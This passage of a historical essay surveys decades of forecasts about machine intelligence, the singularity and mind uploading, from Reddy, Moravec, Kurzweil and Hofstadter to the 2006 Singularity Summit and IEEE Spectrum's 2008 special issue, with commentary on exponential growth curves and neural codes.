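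This was a badly wrong forecast of what people would pay for. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, so McCarthy's share of it comes to about $9 billion. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent around $400 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. At that rate they spent $9 billion in a little over a week, and they planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

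Reddy's premise has held up better than his conclusion. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that even AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. He names four drivers of that progress, three of which require buying a great deal of computing power: training on large amounts of data, learning by trial and error, and longer computation before each answer.

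Reddy had looked to Congress and venture capitalists for the money. Much of it came instead from the profits of companies that were young or did not exist in 2000. Four days after the conference, Google launched AdWords, the advertising business that later helped pay for the researchers who invented the transformer. Reddy had also feared that demand for quick products would crowd out the research. It did not, because language models were worth paying for long before they could do everything a person can. Moravec had told the Stanford audience that sales of each generation of machines would pay for the next. He was right about how the industry would fund itself, though he had expected it to sell robots.

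Some of the people now paying also want the outcome Reddy thought society would refuse to fund. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, traced the idea that people should make way for their machines from Moravec to today's technology executives. Revenue probably matters more than belief here, since a company can buy chips without any view about humanity's successors.

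Reddy's sentence was about robots, and large investments in robots came later. In September 2025 the American firm Figure raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, and the same month it posted a video of its humanoid robot loading a dishwasher. A video doesn't show how often the robot fails. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* describes roboticists as having plenty of venture capital while their machines struggle to untangle cables or chop vegetables. In International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026), the Chinese firm Spirit AI reports 90 per cent success on simple tasks in tidy, structured living rooms. If a robot had a 90 per cent chance of racking each crystal goblet safely, it would rack a dozen without a failure about 28 per cent of the time.

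### A sceptic's utopia

Reddy dismissed the three men's predictions, then predicted teleportation, time travel and immortality himself. He used each word in a sense only slightly more modest than its meaning in science fiction.

He used "teleportation" to mean remote presence. Ten thousand high-definition cameras around a football field would let a viewer at home watch the game from the quarterback's position, and a surgeon could operate on a patient three thousand miles away. Surgeons in New York soon performed such an operation, in September 2001, when they controlled a robot that removed the gallbladder of a woman in Strasbourg.

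Time travel meant talking with the dead through recordings. Two of Moravec's Carnegie Mellon colleagues had filmed an actor as Einstein answering questions, and software chose the clip that fitted what a visitor asked. Joy, who wanted to slow technology down, contributed to the conference in the same format. The audience could type questions to him and get his recorded answers.

To achieve immortality, Reddy proposed recording a person's whole life. Everything the person ever said would fit in less than a hundredth of a petabyte (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and everything they ever saw and did would fit in a few petabytes. Someone could then thaw a frozen embryo of the person's clone and teach the clone all of those experiences in a "rapid, simulated learning environment." Reddy acknowledged that this was not immortality in the classical sense. He didn't explain how the learning environment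 would shorten the eighty years needed to watch eighty years of recordings.

Reddy had been saying much of this for years. In a 1997 talk, *Toward Teleportation, Time Travel and Immortality* (Reddy 2001), he predicted that disk capacity would double every eighteen months and that a petabyte would cost $100 or less by 2025. By the time of the conference he had shortened the doubling time to a year, and expected $100 to buy 30 petabytes by 2020. It actually bought about five terabytes, roughly one six-thousandth of his forecast. A lifetime of speech does fit on a disk or two, but a lifetime of video would cost tens of thousands of dollars to store. Like Kurzweil, Reddy had assumed that steep growth would continue for twenty years, but it slowed.

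Reddy's most accurate forecast undercut his own argument. He expected some people to command thousands of software agents that would search their owners' memories and everyone else's, letting the owners do a month's work in a day. AI agents in 2026 don't yet give most people anything like that speed, but he was right about the direction. However, agents that make a person thirty times as fast must be able to do most of what a skilled person does, which is close to what Moravec predicted. Reddy thought the new elite would mostly live in peace with everyone else, as millions of species do on Earth, but he compared the rare conflicts to those between Native Americans and settlers and conceded that they would be "an uneven contest".

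### Gelernter on minds and software

Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, was the friend of Joy's whom one of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured. He objected to the comparison behind uploading, that the mind is to the brain as software is to a computer. People can move a program from one computer to another, he said, but Joe Schwartz's mind cannot run on Melissa Feinstein's brain. He also argued that no machine would think until it could reproduce the whole range of human thought, including emotion, dreams and the sense of touch. He told the conference that "you'll never get a computer to think" until you have worked out how to make it hallucinate. He meant something nearer to dreaming than to the confident false statements that users of today's language models call hallucinations.

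On 30 November 2006, Gelernter and Kurzweil debated at MIT whether people could build conscious machines or only superintelligent "zombies", which behave intelligently but experience nothing. Rodney Brooks moderated. KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006) gives the transcript.

Gelernter described thought as a spectrum that runs from focused analysis to a state where the mind drifts from one association to the next until the person falls asleep and dreams. Emotion and the ability to see analogies matter more towards the dreaming end. He saw no reason why software couldn't simulate the whole spectrum, but said researchers were not trying. Kurzweil agreed about emotion, and called being funny or expressing love "the most intelligent thing we do".

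They disagreed about consciousness. Gelernter used a version of Searle's Chinese room. He could imagine that running a program by hand would produce powerful intelligence, but not a new consciousness. He argued that this test works on programs but not on brains because software, by definition, has a layer of instructions that can run on any machine, including a person, whereas a brain has no separate layer for someone else to carry out.

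The usual reply to Searle, that there could be a second mind the man wouldn't notice, applies here too. Gelernter granted that he didn't know what would happen with a program billions of pages long, but he saw no reason to expect it to produce consciousness.

Kurzweil answered that the program would be enormously complex, with as many connections as a brain, all computing at once, and that consciousness emerges from such complexity. Gelernter replied, correctly, that running many processors at once only adds speed, since a single old PC could do the same computation one step at a time. Kurzweil could not easily object, because he held that a mind does not depend on the hardware, and whether the steps happen together or one after another is a fact about the hardware. He could still argue that consciousness emerges from the complexity of the program itself.

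Kurzweil said minds aren't portable simply because brains lack "quick downloading ports", which engineers would add. Gelernter said this lack of portability was too important to dismiss as an accident. But portability can't rule out consciousness, because a person whose brain somehow acquired such ports would presumably still have experiences. Gelernter's stronger argument against uploading was that people think with their bodies as well as their brains. Kurzweil accepted that a simulation would have to include the body and its surroundings, which makes the job larger than his count of the brain's connections suggests.

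Gelernter's best example was ultramarine, a blue pigment that painters got at great expense from the stone lapis lazuli. Chemists eventually made a cheap substitute, but until they did, nobody was entitled to assume they could. He could have added that the artificial pigment has essentially the same chemical structure as the natural one, so the chemists succeeded by reproducing the substance, which a computer model of a brain does not do.

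Brooks asked each man what it would take to change his mind. Kurzweil talked about modelling neurons, and Brooks told him he hadn't answered. Gelernter said he would continue "in exactly the same spirit, by not answering the question", then admitted he knew of no general test. He said people credit one another with minds because they are alike, so nobody needs to question a sleeping man before deciding he has a mind. Kurzweil replied that machines modelled on the human brain would be more like people than animals are. His reply does not cover the machines that have since learned to converse, which nobody modelled on a brain in the way he meant.

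An audience member suggested just asking the machine. Kurzweil said that a video-game character could already claim to be angry. Gelernter added that the Turing test rewards a computer for lying about what it is. Both objections apply to language models, which learn to talk about feelings from text that people wrote.

### How Moravec's books looked from close by

People outside Carnegie Mellon had attacked *Mind Children* on moral grounds. A 1995 Wired profile, excerpted on Elon University's website, reported that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice called some of its ideas "horrific". These moral objections have no bearing on whether Moravec's forecasts will come true. Carnegie Mellon itself was friendlier. When the Robotics Institute held a symposium for its 25th anniversary in October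 2004, the programme included Kurzweil and Marc Raibert, the president of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, according to ScienceBlog (2004). The invitation doesn't show that the institute agreed with Kurzweil, but it suggests that the institute took him seriously.

*Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, draws on interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and players of the online game Second Life. Geraci uses the title phrase for the hope of uploading one's mind and living forever. He argues that Moravec and Kurzweil wrote much as Jewish and Christian writers had described the end of the world, and that the idea influenced gamers, philosophers and government research funding. In the Hunger for Wholeness podcast *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, he traces his interest in the parallels to his study of robotics.

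The parallels are real, as anyone can check by reading the texts. Interviews can show that the ideas had reached working roboticists, but claims beyond that are inference. Geraci and Robinson (2019) wrote that scientists and engineers had combined robotics, AI and apocalyptic religious ideas in a new way, but two bodies of writing can resemble each other without one having shaped the other. Showing an effect on funding would require evidence about the officials who awarded the grants. Reddy, who had been dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon until the year before the conference, saw little sign of generous funding in the budgets he quoted.

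Moravec described his motives in an April 2026 interview, when he was 77. Huxiu retold the interview in Chinese in *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026). He grew up Catholic, once called himself a hard-core atheist, and is now agnostic. He said that he had never expected to live to be uploaded, even in the 1990s, and that he doesn't want it now because it sounds uncomfortable and a bit painful. If he remembers correctly, he was not driven by a hope of personal immortality.

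Moravec gave a more ordinary reason for writing the books, a quarrel with his supervisor, McCarthy. McCarthy believed that a 1960s mainframe running at 1 MIPS could be as intelligent as a person once researchers had the right ideas. Moravec had watched a computer of that speed take ten or fifteen minutes to process his robot cart's camera images between moves, and he thought human intelligence would take ten million times more computing power. The calculation that made him look like a wild optimist to the public began as an objection that McCarthy was too optimistic about the hardware.

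Moravec also told the interviewer that he had failed to take Geoffrey Hinton seriously when Hinton was developing neural networks on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s. Moravec thought that imitating the brain's wiring without understanding it was like building a control tower out of bamboo and expecting aeroplanes to land. But the networks worked once there was enough computing power, the one thing Moravec had always said was missing. He could picture machines as humanity's children because he expected people to program every detail of their motives. He no longer thinks people can control them that closely, but he still expects that humanity will have to make way for them.

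## Hofstadter's own verdict

Hofstadter moderated the Stanford panel and left the forecasting to his guests. Over the following years, he gave his own opinion of Kurzweil and Moravec in an essay, a talk and several interviews. In 2023 he said that some of the beliefs behind that opinion were collapsing.

According to The Integrity Papers, Hofstadter told the audience in 2000 that he had organised the event for purely selfish reasons. He wanted a theory that would make sense of both science's discoveries and human experience, and by that standard he heard nothing new. His question predated Kurzweil's and Moravec's 1999 books. In an email interview with the science journalist John Horgan (2025), *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, he recalled writing an essay in about 1993 called "Who will be we, in 2493?" It asked whether the machines that succeeded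 people would count as "us" as a person's great-great-grandchildren do. A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, so the listener who remembered his question at Stanford as being about '93 was nearly right.

He also showed the audience two cartoons. In one, a fish tells another fish that life out of water is a crazy idea, while a frog hops onto land. In the other, a scientist says the same about thinking in silicon, while a robot from the year 2150 appears. The cartoons mocked people who say machines can't think, but the 2150 date was more than a century later than Kurzweil's forecast for such machines.

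### Chess, Chopin and puns

His 1997 symposia at Stanford had dealt with programs that already existed. Stanford News Service listed the topics as chess and Go, language and literature, music, and humour. Each program's supporters were to argue with critics about whether it reproduced human thinking or reached similar results by tricks. Monroe Newborn, who had written an early chess program, thought Deep Blue was thinking when it played. The humour session paired the author of a pun-writing program with the comedian Steve Martin.

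The program that troubled Hofstadter most was EMI, by the composer David Cope, which recombined fragments of a composer's works into new pieces in the same style. His former student Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, describes a test he ran at the Eastman School of Music in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Listeners heard one piece by Chopin and one by EMI, and many of the faculty mistook EMI's for the real Chopin. In 2014 Mitchell heard him tell engineers at Google that EMI had terrified him. He feared that writing like Chopin might take less intelligence than he had believed, though he didn't think the program itself was intelligent.

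### Good food and dog excrement

Hofstadter discussed the forecasts in "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", an essay in *Perspectives on Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005), a collection in honour of John Holland. In *Is the singularity near?*, a blogger at Science and Reason described the essay as a paper about Hofstadter's philosophical reservations and counted him among the less hostile sceptics.

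He was less hostile because he accepted the forecasters' premise. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said he had never seen any reason in principle why a computer could not rival a human mind, but had thought the goal was too far away to worry about. He found the timetable absurd, along with the promises of uploading and immortality that came with it.

In a 2007 interview with the magazine *American Scientist*, Hofstadter compared Kurzweil's and Moravec's books to good food blended with "dog excrement". He thought the good ideas were hard to separate from the bad because both men were intelligent, so he wanted experts to answer them. A physicist could have judged the chip forecasts and a neuroscientist could have judged the claims about scanning brains, but most readers had to accept or reject the whole book.

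He complained in the same interview that nobody in the field asked whether any of this was desirable. Documenting the Coming Singularity (2010), a blog sympathetic to Kurzweil, quotes him: "It's all 'Let's go faster! Faster! Faster!'" This was a fair description of the enthusiasts, but he also said he saw no discussion of that question anywhere. Joy had raised it in *Wired* and again at the symposium Hofstadter organized.

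### The Singularity Summit of 2006

On 13 May 2006 Hofstadter spoke at the first Singularity Summit, in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. The university's Symbolic Systems Program, which had sponsored his event in 2000, hosted it. The press release in Yudkowsky (2006), *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, lists Kurzweil's website, the investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) among the co-sponsors. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, Kurzweil and Thiel co-founded the conference. Hofstadter, a sceptic, had chosen the speakers in 2000, but this time believers chose them and scheduled him straight after Kurzweil.

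The organisers asked Hofstadter how likely it was that a network of "superminds" would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. His talk is listed as "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario" in the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson wrote the next day in *Short Attention Span Theater* that Hofstadter had used his own cartoons to refute Kurzweil's prediction about uploading. Hofstadter's cartoons in 2000 had made fun of people who thought machines would never think, but in 2006 he drew some against Kurzweil, who expected to upload himself into a machine.

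Short Distance Ahead's *The Year Was 2006* (2025) quotes him as saying he would be very surprised if anything remotely like the Singularity happened "in the next 100 to 200 years". The newsletter is written with the help of AI and gives no source for the quotation. But the quotation is consistent with what he told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, that he doubted the Singularity would happen within a couple of centuries, and with what he told Kim in 2023 about his earlier views.

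Dick Lepre, an attendee, reported Kurzweil's standard answer to doubts about timing on Daily Kos. Halfway through its fifteen-year schedule, the human genome project had done 1 per cent of its work, and it did the other 99 per cent in about the next five years. Lepre warned that he might have the numbers slightly wrong, but the growth is arithmetically possible, since going from 1 per cent to 100 takes fewer than seven doublings. The comparison with AI is weaker. Biologists knew that the genome had about three billion letters and had a method for reading them, so they could measure their progress, whereas nobody in 2006 could say what percentage of a mind programmers had finished. Holland had made much the same point when he compared AI with fusion power.

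Hofstadter's main complaint was about other scientists. A short summary of his talk in Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot* says he was concerned that mainstream science neither took the core ideas seriously nor found serious arguments against them. The organisers quoted this part of his talk when they advertised the next Summit. In Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and the wildcard of advanced software* (2007), he says scientists should work out what is on humanity's horizon, and that "not to do so would be hugely irresponsible". The blogger at Science and Reason saw little science in the day's talks but thought this was Hofstadter's best point.

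Hofstadter was largely right. Holland and Koza had raised real objections to the timetable at Stanford in 2000, but each spoke for only a few minutes and nobody published their remarks. Searle had written at length, but about a different question. A scientist looking for a careful published assessment of Kurzweil's dates in 2006 would have found mostly reviews.

### Why an exponential curve has no knee

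In *Reinventing humanity* Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth begins almost unnoticeably, "but beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". He thought people of the early twenty-first century were living in the knee. At the Summit, Hofstadter denied that an exponential curve has a knee. A blogger who had reached page 10 of Kurzweil's new book had made the same objection in the post *Singularity is near* (September 2005).

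If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, its curve on a square chart covering ten years seems to run flat and then turn sharply upwards. One way to locate the turn is to find where the curve climbs at 45 degrees. On a chart covering T years, that point is log₂(0.69T) years before the right-hand edge, so extending the chart moves it.

| Years the chart covers | Value at the right-hand edge | Year in which the curve seems to turn | Height of the year-10 value on the chart |
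|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.2 | full height |
| 20 | about 1 million | 16.2 | 0.1 per cent |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 25.6 | 0.0001 per cent |

Someone who draws the chart in year 10 concludes that the explosion began about three years earlier. Someone who draws it in year 30 puts the start about four years earlier, and sees the first person's explosion as part of a flat line along the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the curve is a straight line.

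The blogger called exponential curves "scale-free", and a reader, Keith Duggar, pointed out that this is wrong. Each exponential curve has a fixed doubling time, which might be a year for one process and a decade for another. But any stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of any other stretch of the same length. A quantity that doubles every year is always 1,024 times as large ten years later, whatever the starting year, so no year on the curve is special.

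Ten days before the Summit, Kurzweil (2006) answered an essay by Kevin Kelly with *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He conceded the mathematical point that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argued that growth becomes explosive when it reaches levels that change people's lives. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million in the same way, and that changed the world.

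This is a good defence of a slightly different claim. The size at which a network starts to matter depends on how many people there are and what they use it for, and you can't read it off a chart of the network's growth. For machine intelligence, the level that matters is human ability. Saying that the world is near the knee therefore means saying that machines are near human ability, which is what Kurzweil was trying to prove. He also believed that the growth rate was rising, and a curve like that bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. That bend has no fixed position either, because the logarithm of such a curve is an ordinary exponential.

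Language models are a good example of the threshold argument, because most people's lives changed suddenly even though the computing behind the models grew at a steady rate. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the computing used to train the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 on, with no sudden jump in 2022. Yet when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, it reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months.

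Hofstadter's other point about the curves was that growth might follow an S shape, rising exponentially at first and then levelling off. An S-curve does have a special point, the middle, where growth begins to slow, but it is very hard to see in advance. On the standard S-curve, a quantity five doublings short of the middle is only about 3 per cent below a true exponential, far less than the scatter in Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil accepted the S-curve for any single technology. In his reply to Kelly, he wrote that nobody may extend the line without checking that new methods will be available when the old ones run out.

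### Kurzweil's fear of death

In a June 2008 interview discussed on Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008), Hofstadter said he thought Kurzweil was optimistic because he was terrified of dying and longed to avoid it. He was touched by the intensity of these feelings, but said that such desperate hopes "seriously cloud his scientific objectivity".

A forecaster's motives don't determine whether a forecast is true. Anyone can check Kurzweil's plot of computer prices, whatever he felt when he drew it. Motives matter more where a forecaster has to use judgement, for instance in choosing which inventions count as milestones or estimating how soon scanners will read a living brain. Those judgements are harder to check, and it is reasonable to trust them less if the forecaster badly wants one answer. Hofstadter's remark is therefore a reason to look hard at the uploading forecast,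 but not much of a reason to doubt the rest.

If fear of death were producing the dates, forecasters should tend to predict human-level AI just within their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no such tendency when they tested 95 dated predictions in 2012. Forecasters of all ages tended to choose dates roughly 15 to 25 years ahead. Kurzweil fits the lifetime pattern, since he would be 81 in 2029, but Moravec is a counterexample. He said he had never expected to live to be uploaded, yet his dates were fairly close to Kurzweil's.

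Hofstadter also had strong wishes about the answer, which he admitted in the same interview. Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI* quotes him as saying that AI's slow progress did not disappoint him at all. If researchers had come close to human intelligence, he would have feared "that our minds and souls were not deep", and he had never wanted that to happen. He preferred a world in which computers were "still very very stupid". Readers who discounted Kurzweil's date because he longed for it should have discounted Hofstadter's estimate of centuries for the same reason. Kurzweil's date has turned out much closer than Hofstadter's estimate.

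### What changed in 2023

Hofstadter was still publicly sceptical in June 2022, when he wrote in *The Economist* about nonsense questions that he and a friend had put to OpenAI's GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been moved across Egypt for the second time, and got the answer October 2016.

A year later he told Kim that seeing one's core beliefs collapse was traumatic. He said he had learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error ruined a program, and had come to see AI as the art of making very rigid systems behave fluidly. He had expected that to take hundreds of years, and thought that even then machines would gradually approach human ability but never pass it. Then machines beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, answered hard questions in ordinary language and wrote poetry. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on minds and self-reference,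 he had guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, and Deep Blue had already proved that guess wrong.

He now thought that machines might soon be far more intelligent than people. Part of him thought this would take five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He compared what was coming to a tsunami, and said that machines might become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. Even if machines did not destroy humanity, he thought, humanity would be a very small thing beside them. He thought about this practically all the time, and it depressed him.

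His view of existing machines also changed. He had long held that a symbol has meaning when it reliably tracks something in the world. The words in the sentence-making program he wrote in the 1960s tracked nothing, because the program picked them at random. ChatGPT still made absurd mistakes, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (4 is a counterexample). But most of its words now matched the world so consistently that he felt he had to grant them meaning. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and did not claim to know how far down it today's systems were. Searle would have rejected the first step, since he held that a program's symbols mean something only to the people who use them.

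The design of the models surprised him too. In his books, a self arises from loops, in which a system represents itself and acts on the representation. Signals pass through a language model in one direction, from input to output, and he had never imagined that deep thinking could come from that. He was right that a single pass runs one way, but a language model produces its answer a piece at a time and reads everything it has written so far before adding the next piece, so it loops through its own text. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which has greatly improved their mathematics, so loops may matter more than he allowed in 2023.

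Hofstadter also concluded that the human mind might be less mysterious and complex than he had thought when he wrote his books. This was consistent with his statement in 2008 that he would draw that conclusion if AI came quickly, but it doesn't follow from the evidence. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 2,500 years to read at sixteen hours a day. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that. A system that matches some of what people do after training on thousands of times as much language does not show that the way people do it is simple.

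Mitchell, who had worked with Hofstadter on a program for solving analogies, was not persuaded by the same models. She argued in *Science* that year that impressive test scores could come from questions the models had already seen in training, or from shortcuts. Models have since solved many unpublished problems, which weakens the first explanation.

Hofstadter still believed, as he always had, that machines could in principle match people, and he still did not want them to. He did not say that Kurzweil had been right about uploading, or that growth curves could predict when something would be invented. He told Kim that handing over to intelligent successors might be acceptable if it took hundreds of years, but he was terrified that it was happening in a few years. He had been able to bear the idea because he thought it was far off, so he became much more frightened when he no longer thought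 so, though his values had not changed.

He had not recovered when Horgan questioned him in June 2025. He called a Singularity "very possible" and compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator for fun. He still would not give a time frame, but he wondered whether to change the title of his old essay again, to "Who will be we, in 2033?" The new year was not a forecast. All his years end in three, which rhymes with "we", and he had been using 2093 when he expected nothing like a Singularity for a century or two. He told Horgan that he was very frightened, but he didn't say whether the machines would count as "us".

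## IEEE Spectrum in 2008 on minds and brains

At the 2006 Summit, Hofstadter had complained that mainstream scientists neither took the Singularity seriously nor argued carefully against it. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, gave several of them space to discuss it. Its special report had about a dozen articles by neuroscientists, a roboticist, an economist, a philosopher, a nanotechnology researcher and several journalists. The editors also collected short answers from ten well-known people in technology and science.

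### The rapture of the geeks

Glenn Zorpette, one of the magazine's editors, opened the issue with *Waiting for the Rapture* (2008). He explained that some people call the Singularity "the rapture of the geeks" after the belief among some Christians that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. Zorpette thought the hope of uploading one's mind was a new form of the old wish to escape death, and he noticed that the people who held it expected the necessary advances to arrive conveniently within their own lifetimes.

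Hofstadter made the same complaint about Kurzweil that month. Zorpette did little to check the forecasts themselves. He asked why a mere journalist should doubt Kurzweil and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He mentioned sweeping extrapolations and a poor grasp of neuroscience, but left the examples to the other contributors.

He also accepted more of Kurzweil's case than his tone suggests. He called the brain "a very powerful and very odd computer" and expected engineers to re-create all its functions, including consciousness, in a machine one day. He disagreed about when. A machine that becomes conscious in 400 years is no use to someone who is afraid of dying now, he wrote, so believers need it to happen within about 25 years. He argued for a later date because the brain is so intricate. That is a good reason to expect uploading to take a long time, but it delays intelligent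 machines only if engineers have to copy a brain to build one.

### Who wrote for the issue

Zorpette said that, with a few exceptions, the editors had found people who had not publicly embraced or rejected the Singularity. The issue was less one-sided than its opening essay. Vinge defended the Singularity, and the economist Robin Hanson took the prospect of very rapid growth seriously. Tekla Perry interviewed Kurzweil and the MIT physicist Neil Gershenfeld, who both thought a singularity was near. The science journalist John Horgan, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and the nanotechnology researcher Richard Jones took the other side. Zorpette also counted Bill Arnold, a semiconductor researcher, among those who found the believers short-sighted. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks fell in between. All three expected conscious machines eventually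 but did not expect people to upload themselves soon.

In Provocative Future's *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008), a blogger wrote that the issue's authors had reserved their scorn for immortality, uploading and runaway AI. He thought these topics distracted people from the profound changes that technology would bring anyway.

The magazine's own scorecard shows how hard it was to sort people by position. Paul Wallich drew it up, dividing people into what the magazine's announcement called "true believers, atheists, and agnostics". It listed the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a true believer who expected the Singularity within 30 years. Bostrom objected that the same entry correctly quoted him as giving less than a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2033. Both could be true, since the 30 years ran to 2038, but "true believer" is an odd label for someone who thought superintelligence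 probably would not arrive in the next 25 years.

In the closing article, *Signs of the Singularity*, Vinge stood by his 1993 statement that, barring a catastrophe, he would be surprised if the Singularity had not happened by 2030. He listed five ways it might come about. Researchers might build superhuman AI, people might become more intelligent by working closely with computers, or medicine might improve the brain directly. The internet and its users together might amount to a superhuman being, and so might the network of small processors inside everyday objects.

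Vinge conceded that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasting "is asking for embarrassment". He relied more on Hanson's image of tasks only people can do as land and tasks machines can do as a rising sea. The land had once been a continent, but by the end of the 1900s only an archipelago was left. Vinge asked whether any of the remaining tasks was safe from machines.

Vinge also thought the last stage might be very fast. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* quotes a passage in which a research group's experiment finally works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". One of his reasons was Slammer, a self-copying program that in 2003 took about ten minutes to infect most of the computers it could reach. The comparison is weak because Slammer was a finished program copying itself onto existing computers, and its speed doesn't show how fast anyone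 could invent a better program.

Vinge died in 2024, six years before the date he had forecast for the singularity. AI has become much more capable since 2008. AI systems now help to build their successors, but so far each generation has taken months and many new chips.

### Ten short answers

The answers appeared under the heading *Tech Luminaries Address the Singularity*. According to a biology blogger's summary of the issue, three of the ten respondents expected a singularity within 70 years.

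| Respondent | Known for | Did they expect a singularity? | Reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Casti | Simulations of complex systems | Yes, within 70 years | The idea is scientifically sound, and only the timing is in doubt |
| Jim Fruchterman | Early text-recognition software | Yes, within 70 years, as a major shift in the rate of change | Futurists predict simple measures of progress better than changes in society |
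| Eric Hahn | Software companies | Yes, within 70 years | Improving people's health and education would do more good |
| Gordon Bell | Early minicomputers | He broadly supported the idea | He couldn't see how one step would lead to the next |
| Esther Dyson | Investing in technology | She was interested in one that would come from biology | None given |
| Douglas Hofstadter | *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | Perhaps, but not for a couple of centuries | Life and intelligence are more complex than believers think |
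| Gordon Moore | Moore's law, co-founding Intel | Not for a long time, if ever | People have bodies and hands as well as intellects |
| Jeff Hawkins | The Palm handheld computer | Never, though machines might pass people quickly | Intelligence needs experience, and growth needs resources |
| Steven Pinker | Psychology of language | No | Being able to imagine a future does not make it likely |
| T. J. Rodgers | Running a chip company | No | If singularities existed, people would have seen one |

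Some of these reasons are poor. Rodgers's reason would rule out anything that has never happened before. Pinker supported his by listing domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars, which he had heard about as a child and which never arrived. But he picked only failures, much as Lanier had accused Kurzweil of picking milestones that fitted the curve. Pinker also wrote that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He was right that it doesn't work alone, but adding more of it to neural networks has solved many more problems than he expected.

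Moore, whose law the forecasters relied on, was sceptical but admitted that he didn't know why. He did point out that people can use their hands as well as think. That point has held up well, because robots are still far worse at manual tasks than software is at intellectual ones.

Hawkins made the most interesting objection. He thought machines would become more intelligent than people, but that their intelligence could not increase explosively because a mind has to learn about the world, which takes time. But in some fields a machine can produce its own experience. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero started from the rules of chess, played against itself on thousands of specialised chips, and overtook the strongest chess program in about four hours. His objection is still fairly strong in fields such as medicine, where someone has to wait to see whether a treatment works.

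The ten answers are hard to compare because the word "singularity" covered three separate questions: whether machines can be intelligent, whether they can be conscious, and whether a person can be uploaded into one. A machine could design better machines without experiencing anything, and it could be conscious without being a copy of anyone. Uploading is much more demanding than the other two because it requires recording a particular brain in enough detail to make it work again.

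### Horgan on the neural code

Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, began with the forecasters' estimate of the brain's computing speed. They assumed a quadrillion connections, each handling ten electrical pulses a second, for a total of 10 quadrillion operations a second. Kurzweil's figure was twice that, based on a tenth as many connections, each working twenty times as fast. Horgan accepted that supercomputers would reach 10 quadrillion operations a second within a decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He objected that the forecasters counted each pulse, or spike, as one operation and ignored everything else in the brain.

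He thought that forecasters also needed the neural code, the rules by which spikes become perceptions, memories and intentions. He explained the candidate codes more fully in a later version of the article, *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, in Scientific American. In the 1930s the British scientist Edgar Adrian found that nerve cells from frogs and eels fire faster as a stimulus gets stronger. This is a rate code, in which only the number of spikes matters. In a temporal code their timing matters too. If 1 stands for a spike and 0 for a pause, the sequences 010101 and 100011 mean the same thing in a rate code, because each has three spikes, but can mean different things in a temporal code. Six intervals allow seven different messages in a rate code, from no spikes to six, and 64 in a temporal code.

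Other researchers looked for codes in the joint activity of many neurons. Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried instead found single neurons that responded to pictures of particular people, such as Bill Clinton. Koch told Horgan that there might be no universal code, because the brain might invent new ones as it needs them. The Nobel-winning neuroscientist Eric Kandel said that nobody had "the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind.

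The neurobiologist Steven Rose argued that uploading would fail even with perfect instruments. He imagined a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain as he watches a red bus come down the street. Nobody could tell from the recording what he was feeling, he said, because his response depends on his whole history, including a childhood incident when a bus nearly ran him over.

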